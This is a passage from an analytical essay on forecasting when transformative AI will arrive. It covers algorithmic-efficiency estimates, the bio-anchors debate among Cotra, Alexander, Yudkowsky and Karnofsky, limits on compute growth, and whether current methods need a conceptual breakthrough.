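A single multiplier E(t) assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on this. They trained modern transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, and compared them with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Nearly all of it comes from the switch to transformers and DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide compute between parameters and data, both of which bring larger gains at larger scales.

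Algorithmic efficiency, E, therefore depends on training compute, C, as well as on time, t. In those two measurements, the advantage was four times larger when the run was 30 times larger. Researchers who track efficiency over a decade in which compute also grew enormously will record fast algorithmic progress, even if nobody has found a better algorithm since the transformer. If compute then stops growing, much of the apparent progress stops too, so a forecast that slows C(t) but leaves E(t) on its old trend is too optimistic.

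Forecasts that start from 2020 also count some of the transformer's advantage twice if they apply a rate of algorithmic progress measured since 2012. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and GPT-3 used it, so a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms already includes its advantage at every scale. The comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 avoids this problem because both are transformers and used similar compute, and it still shows a gain of at least twofold a year.

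Gundlach and colleagues' 20,000-fold figure is a fragile extrapolation. They ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, then extended the trends by five orders of magnitude or more. They also left out better data and post-training.

The table shows how much these disagreements change the year in which effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP. It starts from the largest known training run of mid-2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and applies each rate of algorithmic gain from 2020 onwards. Fivefold growth in physical compute is the present trend, 2.3-fold is how fast Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow, and 1.5-fold is the growth that cheaper chips alone would provide. The dates are calculated from these assumptions, and nobody has published them as forecasts.

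| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute in mid-2025 (FLOP) | Physical growth 5-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra, medium horizon) | 3 × 10^27 | 2034 | 2040 | 2049 |
| 2.2-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 × 10^28 | 2031 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 10^29 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI, December 2025) | 4 × 10^30 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
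| 10-fold (Epoch AI newsletter) | 5 × 10^31 | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |

The algorithmic rate determines both how far developers have already come and how fast they go from here. In the bottom rows, its effect is so large that the growth of physical compute hardly changes the date. The bottom row also puts developers within about one order of magnitude of 10^35 by late 2026. They would then have passed the short-horizon and genome medians, and come close to the medium-horizon one, without producing TAI. That would mean either that R is high or that a tenfold gain on today's tests is a much smaller gain on a transformative task.

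### How the forecasts moved

Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by about 2032 and a 60 per cent chance by about 2064. In her 2022 update, she moved those dates to about 2026 and 2050, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2040. The dates moved mainly because she lowered her standard for what counts as transformative, not because of faster algorithmic progress.

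Davidson's 2023 model allowed AI to speed up the research that improves it. According to Alexander, the model moved the median date from about 2053 to 2043. In 2025, Crox put more recent data into the model and got a date of around 2030 for full automation, about ten years earlier than the model's original setting gave.

Alexander concludes that the early forecasts went wrong mainly on algorithms, which improved by 200 per cent a year instead of the predicted 30. He also argues that correcting this one number would have brought Cotra's model very close to today's forecasts.

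Alexander's growth rates differ from Crox's, though both describe the same mistake. Crox has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. Alexander's corresponding figures are 10.7 and 3.6. The two higher figures differ only in how they treat physical compute. Crox used Epoch AI's direct measurement of four- to fivefold growth, while Alexander multiplied separate trends in spending, prices and the length of training runs, and got 3.6. Crox had noticed that Epoch AI's component trends imply slower growth than its direct measurement. Its 2.6-fold growth in spending and 35 per cent annual improvement in hardware multiply to about 3.5, but it measured 4.6 directly. Over twelve orders of magnitude, using 10.7 instead of 12 changes the date by about six months.

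The lower figures differ by much more. Davidson's 2.5-fold a year is close to what Cotra's assumptions imply for the years after 2025, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives a date of 2050. A total of 3.6-fold a year is harder to derive. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, physical compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year, but in Davidson's settings it only about doubles. The 3.6 might be an average that includes the fast growth Cotra expected before 2025. It also matches Alexander's figure for physical compute alone, so it may be a mistake.

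Alexander also attributes all of Crox's revision to Epoch AI's numbers, but by Crox's own breakdown they account for only part of it. The new growth rates alone move full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The lower requirement, which Crox inferred from work AI could already do, would alone have moved it to 2032. Together, the two changes give late 2028 in the central case, and the mean across Crox's scenarios is 2030.

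### Which mistake mattered most

Cotra's forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was close. She expected it to use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, based on spending of $1 billion at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and the largest known run that year used 5 × 10^26. This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other: computation was much cheaper than she had assumed, and developers spent less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. A group of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-range questions) did far worse. In 2022, they predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

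On the medium-horizon anchor, she expected algorithms to improve about sixfold over the five years. At threefold a year, they actually improved 240-fold. Her forecast of effective compute for 2025 was therefore too low by a factor of about 50, and Alexander says nearly all of the error came from algorithms.

But a factor of 50 is only 1.7 orders of magnitude, which shifts the date by about four years at her growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. To get from 2050 to 2030, a forecaster also has to assume that effective compute will keep growing more than tenfold a year until the requirement is met. The record of the last five years doesn't establish that this growth will continue for the next five.

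An answer to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* agrees that Cotra's dates were too late, but gives a different reason. It says this was mainly because she left out the acceleration that AI itself would cause before TAI arrived. Alexander replies in effect that this acceleration has barely begun, so it can't explain why progress has already been so fast. He seems right about the past, but over the next few years the omission could matter more than anything else in the model.

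How much it matters depends on the returns to software research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Crox used a value of 1.25, so effort that grows 2.4-fold a year makes algorithms three times more efficient each year. If the value is above 1 once AI does the research, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress can accelerate without new hardware. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of 1. It adds that many of them assume too slow a pace of progress and so understate the chance of acceleration. It also says gains that appear only at large scale would limit acceleration, because researchers would need more compute to get them.

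A critic of Alexander's article argues that it is too lenient on Cotra. In ordinary back-of-envelope estimates, the critic says, errors tend to cancel. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this works only when the forecaster has a rough idea of every input, and the critic argues that nobody had one for R. The critic also argues that the worms in the evolution anchor showed that the whole process was disconnected from reality, and that this should have made people distrust the more sensible-looking anchors too. The critic attributes the recent speed-up to reasoning models, a kind of change that Cotra's trends didn't cover. A commenter replies that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so this has added much less than the orders of magnitude that came from training.

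The choice of anchor changes the forecast date about as much as the choice of growth rate does. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold growth a year and 7 years at 10.7-fold. Over twelve orders of magnitude, the faster rate saves 10 years. Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the differences between them barely matter next to the effect of exponential growth, which understates those differences.

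Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought more likely, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit that they start from intuition and choose the inputs afterwards, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. His date is close to what many forecasters now expect, which is a point in favour of the framework, but the framework clearly did little to decide between 2030 and 2050.

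Alexander recounts that an earlier critic, nostalgebraist, saw Cotra's model as a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, would continue. That assumption has mattered little so far, because hardware that improves by 35 per cent a year accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in physical compute on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. It will matter much more if spending stops rising before anybody reaches R. Nostalgebraist also complained, in passing, that Cotra's algorithmic forecast depended on a single study of image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

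Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra entered prices and algorithmic progress as single values, while giving R a wide distribution. Suppose, for example, that twelve orders of magnitude remain, and that growth is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The wait is either 30 years or 10. A forecaster who enters the average rate of 0.8 gets 15 years and gives no weight to either possible wait. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the present median forecast, and fixed growth rates are part of the reason.

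### Why nobody can score the date yet

Most of the retrospectives judge Cotra's median against other people's forecasts. Alexander writes that Crox's 2030 "matches the current vibes", and the critical reply says Yudkowsky won. But TAI hasn't arrived, and current opinion could be as wrong as opinion was in 2020. A November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

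A median date is also a weak claim, because it leaves an even chance that the event comes later, and a single outcome can't show that it was wrong. Cotra's 2020 distribution gave less than a 10% chance to the period that includes 2030, so TAI arriving that year would count heavily against it. If TAI arrives in 2045 instead, her forecast will have been more accurate than nearly all of those now offered as corrections to it.

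One commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* proposed a test, in advance, of whether Cotra's or Yudkowsky's timeline was more accurate. Yudkowsky had never published a forecast, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and a remark of his in late 2022 suggests about 2028. The commenter guessed that Cotra's equivalent date, for AI that could run the economy without people, was 2056. He proposed that Yudkowsky did better if such AI arrives before 2037, which he gave a 55 per cent chance, and that Cotra did better otherwise. The cutoff depends on the scoring rule. If Yudkowsky's date is taken as 2029, the midpoint between the two dates is about 2042, but measuring errors as ratios of the wait from 2020 gives a cutoff of 2038.

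Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He said his answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he had called her dates too late only because she was entitled to ask which way he thought she was wrong. This fairly describes his published criticism, but it means he gave no probability distribution that anyone could score.

Forecasters keep revising their predictions. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated within the year. Within two months, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software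 engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again in August. These milestones will be the first that anyone can check, and they come well before the economic effects that define TAI.

### How long compute can keep growing

The early dates in the table hold only if physical compute grows about fivefold a year until the end of the decade. Epoch AI argues that roughly this pace is feasible until 2030. It would require several gigawatts of power and clusters costing about $200 billion each, close to 1 per cent of American output. A developer can use a cluster for many training runs, so any one model would cost far less, in the billions. Cotra's spending ceiling applied to single runs, and spending on them is still far below it.

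The supply of chips is likely to be the first limit on growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run occupies about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. That capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold. At those rates, a run would need a quarter of all capacity after three to four years and all of it after five to seven. Since no developer will get every chip in the world, growth in the largest runs will probably have to slow to the pace of chip production around 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's more recent figures show capacity growing 2.6-fold over the past year, which delays this by only a few months.

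Spending trends suggest a similar date. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. After three more years of fourfold growth, Anthropic would be spending about $2.5 trillion a year, which no company could raise unless AI was already earning money on a transformative scale.

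Other forecasters agree on the rough timing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expects compute growth to start slowing around 2029. Crox listed the physical obstacles by the size of training run at which each arises: power supply at about 10^29 FLOP, chip production and data at about 10^30, and communication within data centres at about 10^31. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from mid-2025, they would reach these sizes in late 2028, early 2030 and late 2031.

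If a run reaches 10^30 FLOP in 2030 and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, effective compute will be about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, just short of 10^35. If algorithms have improved 2.2-fold a year instead, it will be about 3 × 10^33. Each tenfold increase in effective compute now takes less than a year, but after 2030 it will take much longer. It would take two years if physical compute grew 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 2.2-fold, and about three if algorithmic progress also slowed to Cotra's original rate.

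The probability of TAI in any year should therefore fall once the boom in spending ends. Cotra's 2022 forecast follows this pattern, with almost 4 per cent a year from 2036 to 2040 and only 1 per cent a year in the 2040s. Readers objected that nobody could know the boom would end so close to 2040. She answered that such growth in spending can't last unless it leads to TAI, though she wasn't sure exactly how the slowdown would happen. Epoch AI's figures for chips and spending imply that the slowdown would begin about ten years earlier than she supposed.

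## Deciding whether a new idea is required

Using compute to forecast when transformative AI will arrive makes sense only if some affordable amount of compute would be enough to build it. Many AI researchers doubt this because they think current methods lack an ability that larger models won't acquire. If they are right, developers could build every data centre they have planned and still need a new idea.

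People who argue over whether "scaling is enough" are often defending or attacking different claims.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale alone is enough | With methods frozen, larger training runs keep adding abilities, including those that models now lack | A much larger run predicts text better but makes no progress on the missing abilities |
| Scale is enough with incremental improvements | The missing abilities improve gradually as developers add better data, memory and training tasks | An ability stays flat for years while many well-funded teams work on it |
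| A conceptual breakthrough is required | Most abilities keep improving, but a necessary one stalls until a new method brings a sudden gain | The stalled ability arrives through ordinary refinement |

Compute-based forecasts assume that C(t), the largest affordable training run, and E(t), the gain in algorithmic efficiency, both keep growing until their product reaches R, the training compute needed for transformative AI. If scale alone is enough, C(t) could grow enough to reach R even if E(t) stayed at its present value. If a breakthrough is required, the trend in E(t) doesn't help predict when transformative AI will arrive, because researchers measure E(t) on tasks that models can already do.

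Each claim should also include the date it was made. Someone who said in 2020 that GPT-3's methods would never produce careful reasoning believed then that an idea was missing, but may not believe it now if they think later training methods fixed the problem. People who think a breakthrough is required don't necessarily expect AI to arrive late. The best-known advocate of the view that the method will change expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

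### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky says the arrival of AGI depends on three things: the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about minds and algorithms, and the function that gives the compute needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the second is much harder to graph, and he thinks we know almost nothing about the third. He illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't work out the date of the disaster without knowing the current minimum.

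Cotra estimated the function at the 2020 level of knowledge, then assumed the compute requirement would fall smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that researchers look for the cheapest way to reach the next milestone. He says they will switch to an algorithm that uses computation differently, rather than train her brain-sized network a little more efficiently each year, and her estimates of parameters and training examples may not describe that algorithm at all. He thinks that counting a brain's operations will then be about as useful for forecasting as noting that it runs on 20 watts.

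He also thinks the direction of the error is predictable. Knowledge is rarely lost, so later methods will probably need far less compute than the most efficient method known today. This is why he dismissed an evolution-based estimate of 10^43 operations, which appealed because it didn't require anyone to understand how to design a mind. He is confident that a good design would need less computation than a brain. Neurons seldom fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't true in general.

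His most useful argument is to apply the smooth trend to the past, which implies two things he clearly doesn't believe. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, researchers with the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times its compute. Researchers with pre-2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute.

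Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with the older LSTM supports him on GPT-2. If the transformer's advantage kept growing at the rate they measured until training compute reached about 10^21 FLOP, roughly what GPT-2 used, an LSTM would need around 2,000 times more compute to match it. The true figure is probably lower, because this is a long extrapolation and GPT-2 was less efficient than the transformers they tested. But a factor of two looks far too small. A forecaster in 2016 who extended a smooth trend would have missed the most important change of the next few years.

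Yudkowsky's own example of what might come next was mixture-of-experts designs, which he said might let developers train "slices of brains" on fewer examples, although he doubted that the technique would go anywhere. Developers now use it widely, but they still train these networks by gradient descent on the same kinds of data, and one estimate puts the saving at two- or threefold. E(t) can easily account for a saving of that size.

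He also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. No one has trained a model that large. Models have since improved far beyond GPT-3, but partly through training methods his prediction excluded, so he could fairly say the prediction hasn't been tested.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that Cotra hadn't made the assumption Yudkowsky was attacking. She had treated the brute-force route as a soft upper bound, so a new method would only bring the date forward. She expected her model to understate the chance of TAI in the long run, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by, say, 2075.

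This deals with the complaint that the method will change, but the bound holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought a design close to GPT's probably would, given enough compute and decades of further innovation in methods and training environments. Karnofsky acknowledged room for disagreement on this point and complained that most of the essay was about other things.

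Much of the exchange was about track records. Yudkowsky invoked "Platt's law", the half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median did. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who had read the same analysis arrived at 15 or less. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of about 2010 was impressively good compared with the usual view that nothing of the kind was coming. Platt's law gives a reason to doubt a forecast's date, but no reason to think that a new idea is needed.

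Karnofsky's better argument was that deep learning had produced most of AI's major advances for nearly a decade, so it was odd to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. Earlier researchers may have changed paradigms more often, but probably because they were making less progress.

So far he has been right about this. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred and that the scaling laws have mostly held. It still credits Yudkowsky with expecting earlier dates. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and deep learning seems to be succeeding. His reasoning is sensible but very hard to refute. He allowed that AGI in 2025 might come by a route that some researchers already knew and insisted only that AGI in 2040 would not, so only AGI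 that arrived late and by present methods would prove him wrong.

### What current models might be missing

Someone can predict that the method will change without naming an ability that current methods can't produce. People who do name such an ability don't all name the same one.

Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and has since started a company to pursue alternatives to language models. In September 2026 he still said that these models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that text captures little about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Most of that visual data concerns how things move and what happens when you push them. He wants to build systems that learn to predict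 the consequences of actions in abstract terms, leaving out unpredictable detail.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, worries about how well models generalise. In a November 2025 interview, he said that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform what models can do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every trick. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to have the better career because they have something the first student lacks.

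Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects someone to discover a different and far more powerful way of learning, closer to what the brain does. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by imitating people, whereas people developed language and science without anybody to imitate. He defends a version of an old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. If he is right, R could be unreachable with present methods but already within reach with the right one, and a graph of training compute would give no warning.

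The obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His examples of ideas people could have had much earlier include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat. These give his argument little support, because nobody had spent tens of billions of dollars a year trying to improve the suitcase. His argument is stronger if most of AI's money goes into refining language models, because then far less has gone into searching for alternatives than into AI as a whole.

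Continual learning is the gap people name most often. A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. Whatever it works out during a task exists only in its context, the text it can refer to at one time, and disappears afterwards unless another program saves notes. So a model mostly doesn't get better at a job over several months the way a new employee does.

The developer could keep training the model on records of its work, but this tends to damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Raw records may also be poor teaching material. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* compares this to giving a middle-school pupil the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. Nobody would expect the pupil to become a great scientist that way. Other people first have to turn the notebooks into papers, then into textbooks and problem sets.

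*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. It describes the present recipe as training on human text, then training further in several rounds, then freezing the parameters. It reports "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe won't reach human-level AGI. The missing ingredients it lists include continual learning, far larger working memory, and reliable decisions in situations that respond to what the model does.

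Yet Genewein and colleagues classify continual learning and memory as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new network designs or training procedures. They don't conclude that AGI needs a breakthrough, and they say it may be within reach in a decade or less.

They classify the problems this way because a very large research community is already working on them with frontier-scale models. But hard problems can also attract many researchers, as fusion power has drawn thousands of physicists for decades. This effort does make it more likely that somebody will solve continual learning soon, but it doesn't show whether the solution will be a series of refinements or a new idea.

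### What AI researchers said in 2025

Sceptics most often quote a figure from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of the members who responded, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and slightly over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, so the 76 per cent shouldn't be read as a share of all 475 respondents. The people who chose to answer questions about AGI may also have had stronger views on it than those who didn't.

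A bigger difficulty is the wording. A researcher who thinks deep learning is a dead end would answer "unlikely", but so would one who expects AGI in five years from bigger models plus better memory, if they read "scaling up current approaches" as excluding the better memory. The result is good evidence that few of these researchers thought scale alone would be enough, but it can't be used to estimate how many thought a breakthrough was required.

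AAAI also asked respondents what share of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level. Symbolic techniques use explicit rules and logic, and they dominated early AI. Nearly 62 per cent said at least half. Developers have since made models much better at reasoning by training the same sort of neural network in a new way, with little built-in logic, although the models do use calculators and proof checkers as tools. Many respondents therefore seem to have overestimated the need for symbolic techniques, at least for the kinds of reasoning that tests measure.

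The society published these answers in March 2025, so they also predate most of the progress of the past 18 months. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists three weaknesses that the accompanying panel of 24 researchers identified: poor long-term planning, inability to learn continuously, and no structured memory of past events.

### The case for scale

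The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this case its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that researchers keep trying to build in their own knowledge of a subject, and keep losing to two general methods that use more computation, search and learning. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Richard Sutton doubts language models, though people often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of them. He said in a 2025 interview that they learn from what people have written rather than from the consequences of their own actions, and that they have no goal in the world against which their outputs can be checked. He therefore expects systems that learn continually from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson.

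*The Bitter Lesson* also supports a narrower claim than its admirers sometimes make. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more compute fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. Progress came from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to judge a position without playing it out, and people had to come up with those methods. Sutton's argument is about which ideas succeed, and it is much more consistent with the view that improvements are needed alongside scale than with the view that scale alone is enough.

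The scaling hypothesis explains why predicting text might lead to general ability. In a 2020 essay on it, the blogger Gwern Branwen argued that a network first learns easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar, and that it can then remove the small remaining errors only through understanding. To predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story, for example, a model has to follow the plot. If larger networks keep reducing their errors, they must eventually learn this kind of understanding. The argument's weak point is that the last and most valuable reductions could require more compute than anyone can afford.

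Some AI lab leaders now say they don't expect to need a breakthrough. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has held since 2017 that progress depends mainly on a few inputs, such as compute, the quantity and quality of data, and a training goal that can make use of more of both. He thinks clever techniques matter much less. In a February 2026 interview he stood by this view and suggested that continual learning might not be a serious obstacle.

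These leaders see unreleased models and internal experiments, so their opinions carry some weight, but they also need investors to pay for very large data centres. The sceptics have a stake too, as LeCun and Sutskever both run companies betting on a different approach.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how new a paradigm would have to be. It arranges the main discoveries behind today's chatbots in a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s, through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017, to reasoning models in 2024. It argues that wherever AGI branches off from this tree, it will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well.

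A compute forecast depends heavily on how much AGI's design has in common with today's models. Most of what forecasters have learned about data, chips and scaling laws will still apply if AGI is a transformer with a new kind of memory, but very little will if it shares only the idea of a neural network with today's models, as Byrnes expects.

### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

The most recent large change of method, the development of reasoning models, is a natural test of these categories. The first of these models was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. To train one, developers have an existing language model write long attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, then adjust the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and it does better the longer it works.

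Every part of this existed before the result. Reinforcement learning goes back decades, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps. The network was still a transformer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the change a "kink" in the trend, too small to count as the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky seemed to be predicting.

However, Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages of training have begun to match or overtake the initial pass over text as the largest use of training compute. When a new procedure takes more compute than the one that used to define the field, it is at least reasonable to call it a new paradigm.

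One way to decide is to estimate how much compute the same gain would have required without the new method. OpenAI published scores for three of its models on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 9 per cent of the problems. GPT-4.5, another ordinary language model trained with perhaps ten times more compute, solved 37 per cent. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 87 per cent.

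The extra compute raised the odds of solving a problem from about 1:10 to about 6:10, a sixfold improvement. Reaching an 87 per cent chance takes a further twelvefold improvement in the odds. If every tenfold increase in compute improves the odds sixfold, an ordinary model would need about 25 times GPT-4.5's compute to match o3-mini. At GPT-4.5's estimated price, that would have cost around $10 billion.

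This is a rough calculation from one exam and only two points on the curve, and the models may have seen some of the problems during training. If it is right, whether a new idea was required depends on the budget. No company would have paid $10 billion for a single training run in early 2025, so reasoning training achieved something that nobody could afford to achieve by the old method. A company might pay that much by the end of the decade, and with that budget the same idea looks like a saving of one or two orders of magnitude. Forecasters already include savings of that size in E(t).

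Reasoning models are weak evidence for either side. Recombining familiar parts produced an ability that many people thought required a different kind of system. But a forecaster in 2020 who had only extended the trend in text prediction wouldn't have known when that would happen or how much it would help.

### The gains of 2026

If current methods lacked some general ability to handle the unfamiliar, models should do badly on ARC-AGI-3, which puts them into small video games without instructions. A model has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the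 games.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only repeat what they have seen. It took six months, and no laboratory announced a new paradigm. On the same day, the same model also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context, so more than a third of the available points depended on that software. This is consistent with the idea that better engineering can make up for at least some of the missing memory.

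Other explanations are possible. Once a test is public, developers can train a model on thousands of similar games, so its score may not be comparable with that of a person who has never seen one. OpenAI discloses little about its training methods, so outsiders can't rule out that Astra uses a new idea. The score can also make the change look more sudden than it was. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent leaps in ability come from how researchers score a test, since a model that is slowly improving may get no credit until it solves the problem.

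The mathematical results are harder to attribute to practice. Examples in a version of Genewein and colleagues' paper updated this autumn include a proof about when solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. They also include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In software, AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and have found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Some of the claims are still provisional, and OpenAI says the manuscripts without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

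A machine without ideas couldn't have produced these achievements, so one old version of the missing-idea argument, that models can't discover anything, is no longer plausible. But nearly all the achievements are in fields where a computer can check whether the work is right, which reasoning training also requires. They are much weaker evidence that models can choose a research question, run a department, or do other work in which feedback comes late and is hard to interpret.

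Of the three weaknesses the AAAI panel identified, planning has improved most. METR's time horizon has risen from about half an hour for late-2024 models to at least 16 hours. Memory has improved through larger contexts, saved notes and better ways of searching them, but models still fall short of remembering what happened last month and why it mattered. Continual learning has changed least, because developers still freeze a model's parameters before releasing it.

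Developers release new versions every few months, and each can be trained using lessons from earlier ones. A company that retrains its models often enough may get many of the benefits of continual learning without solving the underlying problem. This works best for lessons useful to many customers. It helps less when a small firm needs a model to learn its employees' habits within days.

The remaining failures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The six models that fell short in Epoch AI's trial on its own work may lack a way of learning on the job. Or they may be slightly too unreliable at every step, which more training would fix. Either problem would produce the same bad report at the end of the week. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines, and ambiguous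 evidence like this is one reason why.

### Defining a breakthrough in advance

Evidence often fails to settle whether a breakthrough is needed because people decide what counts as a breakthrough after seeing what worked. When a method works, those who expected scaling to succeed can call it an obvious next step, while those who expected a new idea can call it that idea. People have described reasoning models in both ways.

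Researchers disagree even about what produced the past decade's gains in efficiency. Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many small changes that add up, whereas Gundlach and colleagues credit two large ones. The two accounts suggest very different views of how often AI has needed a major idea. They conflict partly because the transformer's advantage depends on scale. At the scale of GPT-3, its predecessor might have been too expensive to use. An idea like that looks small in the experiments where researchers discover it, so they may already have published the next one without anyone noticing its importance.

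A claim that an idea is missing is much more useful if it specifies the ability, the methods that supposedly can't produce it, and a date. To test continual learning, a company could give a model and a capable new employee the same unfamiliar job for three months, allowing the model notes and search tools but no retraining, and compare each one's mistakes in the first week with those in the last. If the person improves steadily and the model levels off after a few days, the company could repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the gap narrows a little each time, that would suggest that incremental improvement is enough, whereas a gap that stays the same through several generations, while scores on everything else keep rising, would be the best evidence yet that a new idea is needed.

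## Putting a probability on a missing idea

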